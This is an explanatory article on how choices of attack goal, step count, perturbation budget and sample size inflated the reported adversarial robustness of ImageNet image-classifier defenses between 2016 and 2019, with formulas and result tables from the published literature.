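# How evaluation choices inflated the reported robustness of early ImageNet defenses

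## How robustness to adversarial images is measured

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks that assign a photograph one label from a fixed list. Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups published defenses, mostly new ways of training the network, and reported that the defended networks kept a good part of their accuracy under attack. Later tests found much lower accuracy, in one prominent case below 1%. Some of the original claims were wrong, while others held only against a weaker attacker than a reader would guess from the number alone. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how robustness is measured.

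### Images and budgets

The tests use ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Its standard version comes from an annual competition, which its organizers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). This version has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, including 120 breeds of dog. It has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. The organizers withhold the labels of the 100,000 test images, so robustness researchers generally use the validation images.

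A color image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the most that any one of these numbers may change. Mathematicians call this an L-infinity limit. With a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. With 16/255, it can become anything from 104 to 136, or at most 6.3%. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image at once.

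Such small changes do damage because the attacker can change every input at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a unit that computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though each one moves by only ε. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time, assigned to a photograph using an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

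*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a budget as large as 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image solid gray, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. A budget of 16/255 is about an eighth of that.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies the goal, knowledge and limits of the attacker that a defense should withstand. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image on one network and tries it on another without using the second network's weights. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label. The attacker may choose that label at random (a random-target attack) or use the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability (a least-likely-class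 attack).

### One step or many

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss. Most white-box attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise that loss. The loss, *L*(θ, *x*, *y*), is high when a network with weights θ gives little probability to the correct label *y* of image *x*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises.

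The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes this gradient once and moves every value by the whole budget:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

A single step would be the best possible attack if the loss rose linearly across the whole budget. In a real network, the gradient is reliable only near the image, so a single step of 16 levels may not raise the loss much. To make the attack targeted, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, replace *y* with the target class and subtract the step instead of adding it, which makes the target more probable.

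Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection. After each step, the projection moves any value more than ε from the original back to exactly ε away.

The number of steps in an attack has to suit the step size. With steps of one level and a budget of 16/255, an attack that starts from the original image and stops after ten steps leaves at least six levels of the budget unused at every pixel value. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in levels. That gives 5 steps at 4/255 and 20 at 16/255, slightly more than enough to use the full budget. Larger steps reach the edge of the budget sooner but can jump over a narrow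 region where the label changes. Attacks had become much longer by 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran between 100 and 10,000 steps in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, as many as the attack needed to stop improving.

PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget, since the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide. The tester can also restart it from several such points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD. Their images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), so the evidence did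 not directly cover ImageNet.

The same work gives the standard formulation of adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice, each training round attacks the current network and then updates the weights on the resulting images. If the inner search were exact, a loss near zero would amount to a guarantee of robustness on those images. PGD only approximates this search, so an adversarially trained network needs testing like any other.

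### Robust accuracy and targeted success

Robust accuracy, in the strict sense that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use, is the share of images that the classifier *C* labels correctly under every allowed change:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\right]$$

The bold 1 counts one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network; the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. What researchers report is accuracy against some particular attack *A*. For targeted attacks they may report the success rate instead, the share of images that end up in their target class *t*. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, define the two as

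$$\mathrm{Acc}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(A(x_i))=y_i\right], \qquad \mathrm{Success}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[C(A(x_i))=t_i\right]$$

Accuracy under attack and the targeted success rate need not add up to 100%, because the network can assign an image to a class that is neither the correct one nor the target. Few images end up in such a class when the attack nearly always succeeds. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports 98.6% targeted success and 0.6% accuracy for a defended ImageNet network attacked with random targets and perturbations of up to 16/255, which leaves 0.8% of images in other classes.

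When a targeted attack mostly fails, its success rate is a poor guide to accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports results for an ImageNet network with 72.70% accuracy on unchanged images. At a perturbation size of 4/255, a random-target attack succeeded on 0.40% of images, while an untargeted attack cut accuracy to 47.00%. Subtracting the 0.40% from 100% would give 99.6% "robustness" for a network that misclassifies more than a quarter of unchanged images. The two results come from different attacks, so they cannot be combined into a single breakdown of outcomes.

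Dong and colleagues calculate untargeted success rates as a share of the images that the classifier got right before the attack, not of all *N* images. A 90% untargeted success rate against a network with 70% clean accuracy therefore leaves about 7% accuracy, not 10%.

The attacker's goal also affects how much a result proves. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a chosen wrong class, so it is harder to carry out and easier to resist than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any error. Engstrom and colleagues point out that testing a defense only against random targets supports a weaker claim than testing it against untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues agreed that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, but still recommended random targets for attacks on ImageNet, where confusing two dog breeds may mean little.

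### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

An image counts toward true robust accuracy only if the classifier is right at every point within the budget. An attack checks a few of those points. If it finds an error, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, it may have missed an adversarial example. Measured accuracy is therefore always at or above the true value. A weaker attack, which breaks only some of the images that a stronger one breaks, gives the same measured accuracy or a higher one.

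A network with no defense is the clearest example of how loose the limit can be. Kurakin and colleagues tried several attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network that was about 78% accurate on unchanged images. Its accuracy on the 50,000 validation images was as follows.

| Attack on the undefended network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least-likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
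| Several steps, untargeted | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Several steps, least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Testing with only the one-step attack would have measured this network's accuracy at 16/255 as 29.5%, when the true value is at most 0.7%. The untargeted search in the middle row did far worse than the targeted one with the same number of steps, although an untargeted attack should do at least as well because any wrong label counts as success. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting particular classes sometimes works better in practice, and advise trying both.

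In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between a model's true and measured risk its "obscurity to an adversary". They found a large gap in a defense that removes suspected perturbations from ImageNet images before classification. With perturbations of size 2/255, the defense's accuracy was 75% under the original style of evaluation and 0% under a stronger attack.

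Certified methods give a lower limit on robustness by proving that no allowed change to a given image can alter the label the network assigns it. According to Croce and colleagues, these methods often greatly underestimate robustness, especially when the network was not trained for certification. The evidence on the robustness of the ImageNet defenses of 2016 to 2019 consists almost entirely of upper limits.

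### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples still exist but a model's gradients do not lead attacks to them. It is the most common way for a weak defense to look strong, because FGSM and PGD depend entirely on the gradient. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. A defense may contain an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. It may add randomness, which makes a gradient computed on one run wrong for the next. Or it may chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Designers can also cause masking by accident, because training may produce a network with unhelpful gradients.

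"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, which hinder attacks that use the model's gradients to find adversarial images. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially. Both of the ImageNet defenses it examined fell to 0% accuracy under attack.

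Testers can look for several signs of gradient masking. One-step attacks may succeed more often than multi-step attacks, or transfer attacks more often than white-box attacks, even though multi-step and white-box attacks should be stronger. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. An attack with no limit on perturbation size may fail to reach 100% success. None of these signs is conclusive, and their absence does not rule masking out. An adaptive attack, designed for the defense being tested, is a more demanding check.

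### Four choices in a test

Anyone who tests an ImageNet defense has to choose the attacker's goal, the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps and the number of test images. Attacks with random targets are easier to defend against than untargeted attacks, and using too few steps makes the measured accuracy too high.

An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can make every change that 4/255 allows, and many more, so true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. A larger budget cannot by itself raise the measured accuracy either, provided the attack uses it sensibly. The one-step attack in the table does not, because it always uses the whole budget in one step, and accuracy rises from 27.2% at 8/255 to 29.5% at 16/255. Carlini and colleagues treat any such rise as a sign of a flawed attack. A surprisingly high accuracy at 16/255 therefore needs an explanation other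 than the larger budget, and the attack's goal and number of steps are the natural places to look.

Evaluations also differ in how many images they use. Kurakin and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images, while Athalye and colleagues and Dong and colleagues each drew 1,000 at random. The smaller sample takes much less computing but adds sampling error, which can make the measured robustness too high or too low.

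## Single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, 2016 to 2018

Before 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues scaled it up to ImageNet, using Inception v3, the type of network whose undefended results appear in the table above. At a budget of 16/255, their defended network kept 73.9% accuracy under one attack and 1.5% under another that had the same goal and test images but used a different number of steps.

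### Training on one-step examples

Each training batch held 32 images. The researchers replaced 16 of them with adversarial versions, which they made by taking a single step toward the class that the network, in its current state, found least likely. The loss gave the two halves of the batch different weights:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(\theta, x_i^{adv}, y_i)\right)$$

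Here *m* = 32 is the batch size, *k* = 16 is the number of adversarial images and λ = 0.3 is their relative weight, so the adversarial half of the batch carried about 23% of the total weight. The single step approximates the inner maximum in the formulation of adversarial training given earlier, and it needs only one extra gradient per adversarial image. The researchers also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation, lowered accuracy on unchanged images and produced no robustness that they could measure.

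"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" found that a network trained at one fixed perturbation budget became robust only at that budget. The paper therefore used a new budget for every training image, drawn from 0 to 16/255, with small budgets more likely than large ones. It then tested the network on all 50,000 validation images.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
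|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least-likely class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Several steps, least-likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Several steps, untargeted | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Single-step adversarial training raised accuracy against the one-step attack at 16/255 from 29.5% to 73.9%, but raised it only from 0.7% to 1.5% against the multi-step version of the same attack. The gap between the two attacks is already large at 2/255, where the rule for choosing the number of steps gives only two or three, so exposing the weakness did not require very long attacks.

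Kurakin and colleagues themselves reported that one-step training does not confer robustness to iterative attacks, and they gave the figures. The abstract mentions the robustness to one-step attacks but not this failure, which is reported only in the body. The researchers suggested that much larger networks might do better. Networks with twice the usual number of filters per layer were nearly as accurate under one-step attacks as on clean images, but no network they trained came close to its clean accuracy under iterative attacks.

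### Label leaking

The researchers chose a least-likely-class attack for training because a network trained on FGSM examples and tested with FGSM was more accurate on attacked images than on unchanged ones. Its accuracy was 87.0% under attack at 16/255 and 88.7% at 8/255, compared with 76.6% with no attack.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, then changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network that sees many such images in training can learn to recognize the change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the one-step least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label. That network had 77.3% accuracy on unchanged images and between 72.0% and 73.4% under attack. The effect had gone unnoticed on MNIST because it was small. An adversarially trained MNIST network from earlier work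 leaked only 79 labels in 10,000 test images, fewer than the ordinary errors caused by the attack.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, questioned this explanation. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step least-likely-class examples, which are built without the true labels. Its accuracy still rose from 92.3% on unchanged images to 95.2% under FGSM at 16/255, while a multi-step untargeted attack at only 4/255 cut it to 9.2%. They found that the gradient a short distance from the original image tended to point slightly against the gradient at the original, so that moving further in the original direction lowers the loss. On this account, label leaking is largely a by-product of gradient masking.

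The ImageNet evidence fits the original explanation somewhat better. In a comparison partway through training, Kurakin and colleagues also used FGSM to test a network trained on least-likely-class examples. It scored between 72.2% and 76.2%, below its 76.3% on unchanged images. The two mechanisms could well operate together.

Because of label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM "or other methods defined with respect to the true class label". They recommended one-step methods that do not use the label directly, for instance by substituting the network's prediction. This advice is sound for one-step attacks, but read literally, it also applies to multi-step untargeted attacks, where their experiments had found no leaking.

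### An untargeted attack that was too weak

A separate problem was that the multi-step untargeted attack was weak even against the undefended network. At 16/255, it left that network with 25.9% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for the multi-step least-likely-class attack (see the earlier table). It failed on about a third of the images it could have made the network misclassify.

A single faulty network is unlikely to be the cause. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Kurakin and colleagues ran the same attack on four undefended networks, including the newer Inception v4, and measured error rates of only 73% to 79%. The same three researchers had reported a similar result in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), where they noted, without giving a reason, that the untargeted attack stopped improving as they raised the budget.

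Others did not reproduce the weakness. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran an ordinary multi-step untargeted attack on an undefended Inception v3, with a budget of 16 levels and ten steps. The network misclassified all 1,000 test images, which it had classified correctly before the attack. When they used steps of one level, as Kurakin and colleagues had, the success rate also quickly reached 100% as the budget grew, so step size does not explain the difference. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also reports a 100% success rate for the basic attack on Inception v3.

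Kurakin and colleagues did not explain the weak row, and later work does not seem to have settled the matter. One candidate is rounding error, but this is a guess. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to label *y*. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y) = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\right)\nabla_x z_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k* and *z*ₖ is the raw score from which the network computes it. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, every term in brackets is close to zero. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient should not care how small the gradient is. But *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) points out that ordinary computer arithmetic can round a tiny gradient to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction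 at all. A least-likely-class attack starts from the opposite position. The target's probability is close to zero, so the bracket for that class is close to −1 and the gradient is unlikely to vanish.

One detail of the results fits this guess. After the untargeted attack at 16/255, the undefended network ranked the correct label first for 25.9% of images and in its top five for 28.8%, so the label ranked second to fifth for fewer than 3%. The attack seems to have either worked thoroughly on an image or had no effect on it, as one would expect if it never got started on some images.

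There is also evidence against the rounding explanation. Kurakin and colleagues trained with label smoothing by default, which discourages extreme confidence and should make such rounding rarer. The attack that reached a 100% success rate in 2017 also used the same kind of loss. A fault in the 2016 attack code would explain the row equally well. Researchers still study rounding in these gradients. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives limits on the error, including for targeted attacks that have not yet succeeded.

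Whatever the cause, the published numbers made targeted attacks look stronger than untargeted ones, so anyone comparing them in 2017 would reasonably have chosen the least-likely-class attack as the harder test. Kurakin and colleagues also preferred this attack because, like Athalye and colleagues later, they thought it mattered little if a model mistook one dog breed for another.

### Why one-step training fails

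Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the gap between one step and many. Training against a one-step attack can reach a low loss in two quite different ways. The network may become robust, so that no allowed change raises its loss much. Alternatively, training may cause gradient masking, by curving the loss surface so sharply near each image that the one-step attack falls far short of the worst case:

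$$L(\theta, x_{adv}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

They called this second outcome a degenerate minimum. It lowers the training loss just as much as real robustness does, because the network's weights determine both how well it classifies the attacked images and how strong the attack is.

Measurements on the defended network from 2016 supported the explanation. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network, even though the average gradient size had grown from 0.10 to 0.17. Images built on the defended network were also less effective against undefended networks, which suggests that training had weakened the attack itself.

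A small change to the attack restored much of its strength. Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a step in a random direction, to get away from the sharply curved region, and then used the other half for a normal gradient step toward the least-likely class. With a budget of 16/256, this raised the defended network's error rate on 10,000 random test images from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random step raised it only to 58.3%, although they were the stronger attack on the undefended Inception v3.

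The result also undermined a conclusion from 2016. Kurakin and colleagues had inferred that their defense offered some indirect protection against attackers who do not have the weights, because the multi-step examples it could not resist rarely transferred between undefended networks. Of the multi-step least-likely-class examples that fooled one Inception v3, only 13% fooled a second one trained from a different random start, compared with 56% for FGSM. But one-step examples do transfer, and those built on an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3% errors on the defended network, compared with 26.6% for those built from the defended network's own gradients. Greater weakness against transferred examples is one of the signs of gradient masking described earlier.

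### Ensemble adversarial training

A network can weaken the attacks it trains on when they are built on the network itself. Ensemble adversarial training therefore takes some of the attacks from other networks, which the network in training cannot influence. Tramèr and colleagues alternated at random between one-step examples built on the network in training and ones built on other networks with fixed weights.

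They trained three networks this way: an Inception v3 with two fixed source networks, another Inception v3 with three, and the larger Inception ResNet v2 with two. They tested these networks on examples built with five attack methods on three undefended networks that had played no part in training, and reported the worst result from 20 transfer attacks in all. They again used a budget of 16/256 and a sample of 10,000 images.

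The Inception v3 trained with three sources had a worst-case error rate of 33.4%, compared with 40.8% for the 2016 defense and 51.2% for an undefended Inception v3. Its error rate on unchanged images was slightly higher, at 24.2% against 22.0%. The Inception ResNet v2 did best, with error rates of 27.0% in the worst case and 20.2% on unchanged images.

Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness to transfer attacks only. They stated that their networks were not robust to white-box attacks, either multi-step or with the random first step. They omitted the error rates for brevity, saying that they were similar to those of the 2016 defense. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) later listed a white-box accuracy of 1.3% for ensemble adversarial training, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 defense and 0.7% for ordinary training. The 1.3% is consistent with what Tramèr and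 colleagues had claimed, but it shows that 66.6% accuracy under transfer attacks was a poor guide to accuracy against an attacker who has the weights.

Tramèr and colleagues derived a bound on the errors that a future transfer attack could cause. The bound is useful only if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the attacks used in training, which nobody could check in advance.

The Inception ResNet v2 had an early outside test in a competition at the NIPS conference in 2017, where other teams submitted attacks without access to the defended network. It came first among 70 defenses in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The organizers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the network was 97.9% accurate without any attack. The defense that eventually won the competition also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks.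 The defense with the best worst-case accuracy randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network, and was at least 53.6% accurate against every submitted attack.

### Stronger transfer attacks

The condition on future attacks failed within months. In the same 2017 work that broke the undefended Inception v3, Dong and colleagues made multi-step attacks transfer better by adding momentum. At each step the attack adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to a running total, and moves in the direction of the total:

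$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

With μ = 1, all past gradients count equally, so the source network's peculiarities at any one point have less influence. The attack on each of the three ensemble-trained networks used images built on six other networks at once: four undefended networks and the other two ensemble-trained ones. Between 23.3% and 40.3% of these images fooled the target network.

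Kannan and colleagues built their adversarial examples on a network trained with their own defense, logit pairing, which included multi-step adversarial training. Their strongest attack pushed each image toward a random class over several steps and cut the accuracy of ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. The 66.6% figure matches the Inception v3 with three sources, which was 75.8% accurate on unchanged images. The attack therefore caused errors on about 38% of the images that this network would otherwise have classified correctly, similar to the momentum attack's 40.3% on the same type of network. All of Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet attacks were targeted, so an untargeted attack from the same source might have lowered accuracy further.

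They hypothesized that the earlier tests had used only source networks with no adversarial training or with training on one- or two-step attacks, and that examples from networks trained on multi-step attacks transfer better. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Na and colleagues give some support to the broader idea that the source matters. A network with one-step adversarial training kept 55.8% accuracy against multi-step examples from an undefended source, but only 28.5% against examples from a source trained the same way. However, Tramèr and colleagues had found no weakness when they tested one of their ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks on examples from the other.

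By 2019, attackers no longer needed a defended network to build their examples on. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) observed that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary ones do, so an example tuned closely to an ordinary network tends to fail against a defended one. They looked for changes that would still work if the image shifted by a few pixels. They did this by blurring the gradient before taking its sign, which adds almost no computation. When the attack also randomly resized and padded the image, examples built on four undefended networks fooled the three ensemble-trained networks 78.0% to 84.8% of the time.

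The table compares the three tests, all with a budget of about 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues reported errors on all images, including those the network got wrong without an attack, so the first column converts their figures into the approximate share of correctly classified images that the attack made the network misclassify.

| Ensemble-trained network | Original test, 2017 | Momentum attack, 2017 | Translation-invariant attack, 2019 |
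|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two sources | 14% | 37.6% | 84.8% |
| Inception v3, three sources | 12% | 40.3% | 82.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 9% | 23.3% | 78.0% |

The original test used 10,000 random images, the momentum attack used 1,000 that all the networks classified correctly, and the 2019 attack used 1,000 from the NIPS competition. With 1,000 images, sampling error is about three percentage points either way, far too small to explain the differences in results.

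The claim of strong robustness to transfer attacks therefore failed under its own threat model, because the attacker still had no access to the defended network's weights and the budget had not grown. Transfer attacks have since improved further. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate above 98.6% across seven ImageNet networks, four of which served as sources for the attack.

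## The 2018 advice to attack ImageNet models with random target classes

In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues made a remark about how they attacked other people's defenses. Because of it, Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks on ImageNet. By the end of the year, researchers were citing the remark as a standard for testing their own defenses.

### From a remark to a protocol

The advice comes from a short description of datasets and models in the first version of "Obfuscated Gradients". Athalye and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the entire MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. For ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images, each with a random target class. They called this "a strictly harder problem" for the attacker and "a more meaningful metric, especially for this dataset", and gave a German shepherd mistaken for a Doberman as an example of a trivial error.

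The same concern about trivial errors had led Kurakin and colleagues to introduce the least-likely-class attack in their 2016 work on printed and photographed adversarial examples. They wanted more interesting mistakes on ImageNet, such as a dog labeled as an airplane, but thought untargeted attacks were good enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose few classes are quite distinct. Like Athalye and colleagues, they were deciding how to demonstrate an attack.

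Kannan and colleagues applied the idea to a defense. They credited Athalye and colleagues with the view that targeted accuracy is a "much more meaningful metric" on ImageNet, though they added the word "much" themselves. Following the recommendation as they understood it, they reported only targeted results. They also trained their networks only on targeted attacks. They disclose both decisions in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives the headline accuracy without mentioning that the attacks were targeted.

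Athalye and colleagues revised the passage in July 2018. They now described targeted attacks as the more meaningful metric for evaluating attacks, and added that for a defender, arguing robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder task. In the same month Engstrom and colleagues, a group that included Athalye, wrote that the recommendation was about attacks on ImageNet classifiers and did not extend to adversarial training or to showing that a defense is secure.

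The February version already contained the principle behind this correction, but Athalye and colleagues had not yet applied it to the choice of target. In the introduction to their case study, they noted that an attacker needs only one way around a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

The practice spread despite the clarification. Later in 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues described random targets as following "common protocols" for ImageNet in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, citing both Athalye and colleagues and Kannan and colleagues. They too used targeted attacks for both training and testing.

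### The case for random targets

There are good reasons to distrust untargeted results on ImageNet. Some of its classes are close to synonyms. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, and two different classes are named "maillot". An attack that moves a photograph between such classes shows almost nothing about the network. A network may also be nearly undecided between two similar breeds before any attack, so a tiny change to the image is enough to switch its prediction.

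Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label, and some labels are wrong. An untargeted attack can therefore count as successful when it changes the network's prediction to another object in the picture, or from a wrong label to the right one.

Finally, real attackers usually want a particular result. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. An attacker who can only turn one dog breed into another may gain nothing useful, while one who can produce any class that someone else picks has a great deal of control over the network.

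The most direct evidence on how often this happens comes from Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They took 19,025 validation images that seven undefended networks all classified correctly, pushed each image toward a selected class on one network, and checked which wrong class the other networks chose. This produced 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred. In 71% of cases, the wrong class was already among the network's five most likely classes for the unchanged image.

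They also grouped the classes by meaning, using the hierarchy ImageNet is built on. The table compares how often their adversarial examples stayed within the original group with how often a random target would. The random-target column follows from the number of classes in each group.

| Group of the original image | Classes in group | Random target in same group | Adversarial examples that stayed in group |
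|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% |
| Birds | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% |
| Insects | 27 | 2.6% | 56.9% |
| Snakes | 17 | 1.6% | 53.1% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 1.6% | 44.3% |
| Felines | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% |

The dog-breed worry is well founded. Random targets mostly avoid the problem, although about one in eight targets for a dog photograph is still another canine. Dog images also seem unusually easy to attack, since canines made up 13% of the source images but 18% of the adversarial examples.

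This worry applies to only some of the errors. Confusions between one canine and another accounted for about 16% of all the adversarial examples, so most of the errors would remain if a tester ignored them. It is unclear how well these figures apply to the defenses of 2016 to 2019, because Ozbulak and colleagues studied transfer attacks on undefended networks, and one of their two attacks had a budget of 38/255, more than twice the largest budget in most of the ImageNet tests. A white-box attack on a defended network at 4/255 might produce a different mix of errors.

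### Three attack goals as formulas

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* defines a loss for each of three goals, which makes the differences easy to see. Write *z*ₖ for the network's raw score for class *k*, as before, and *y* for the correct class. The attacker looks for the allowed change δ that makes one of these quantities as large as possible:

$$\text{Random-target:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; z_r(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$$

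$$\text{Untargeted:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; z_s(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta), \qquad s = \arg\max_{i \ne y} z_i(x+\delta)$$

$$\text{Multi-targeted:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{i \ne y}\; z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$$

In the random-target attack, *r* is a wrong class drawn at random and kept fixed. In the untargeted attack, *s* is whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, so it can change during the attack. The multi-targeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and counts the model as fooled on an image if any search succeeds.

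The last two formulas have the same maximum in principle, since both allow any wrong class, but the multi-targeted attack searches for it more thoroughly. An untargeted attack tends to pursue the class that looks most promising early on, which may not lead to a successful attack. On CIFAR-10, with only nine wrong classes to try, switching from the untargeted to the multi-targeted attack lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy from 55.26% to 49.79%. ImageNet has 999, and the researchers left the multi-targeted attack out of their ImageNet results because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs.

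The first formula shows how a random-target attack can miss its target and still cause an error. The network misclassifies the image once *z*ᵣ is higher than *z*ᵧ, but a targeted success requires *z*ᵣ to be higher than the score of every other class too. An attack that pushes a photograph of a Doberman toward "teapot" may make the network predict "Rottweiler", which lowers robust accuracy but does not count as a targeted success.

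Kannan et al. and Xie et al. both reported accuracy, so their figures include these accidental errors. But the attack still aimed for a random target such as "teapot", when "Rottweiler" may have been much closer. Accuracy under a random-target attack is therefore usually a looser upper bound on true robust accuracy than accuracy under an equally thorough untargeted attack.

### Reachable classes

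Suppose an attacker can make a network misclassify an image as exactly 3 of the 999 wrong classes within the budget. A randomly chosen target has a 0.3% chance of being one of those three. An untargeted attack that searches well always succeeds, because reaching any of the three is enough. If every test image were like this, a perfect random-target attack would have a success rate of 0.3%, even though the network's true robust accuracy would be zero.

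Drawing ten different random targets per image would still give only about a 3% chance of including at least one of the three reachable classes. Raising that chance to one half would take about 206 targets.

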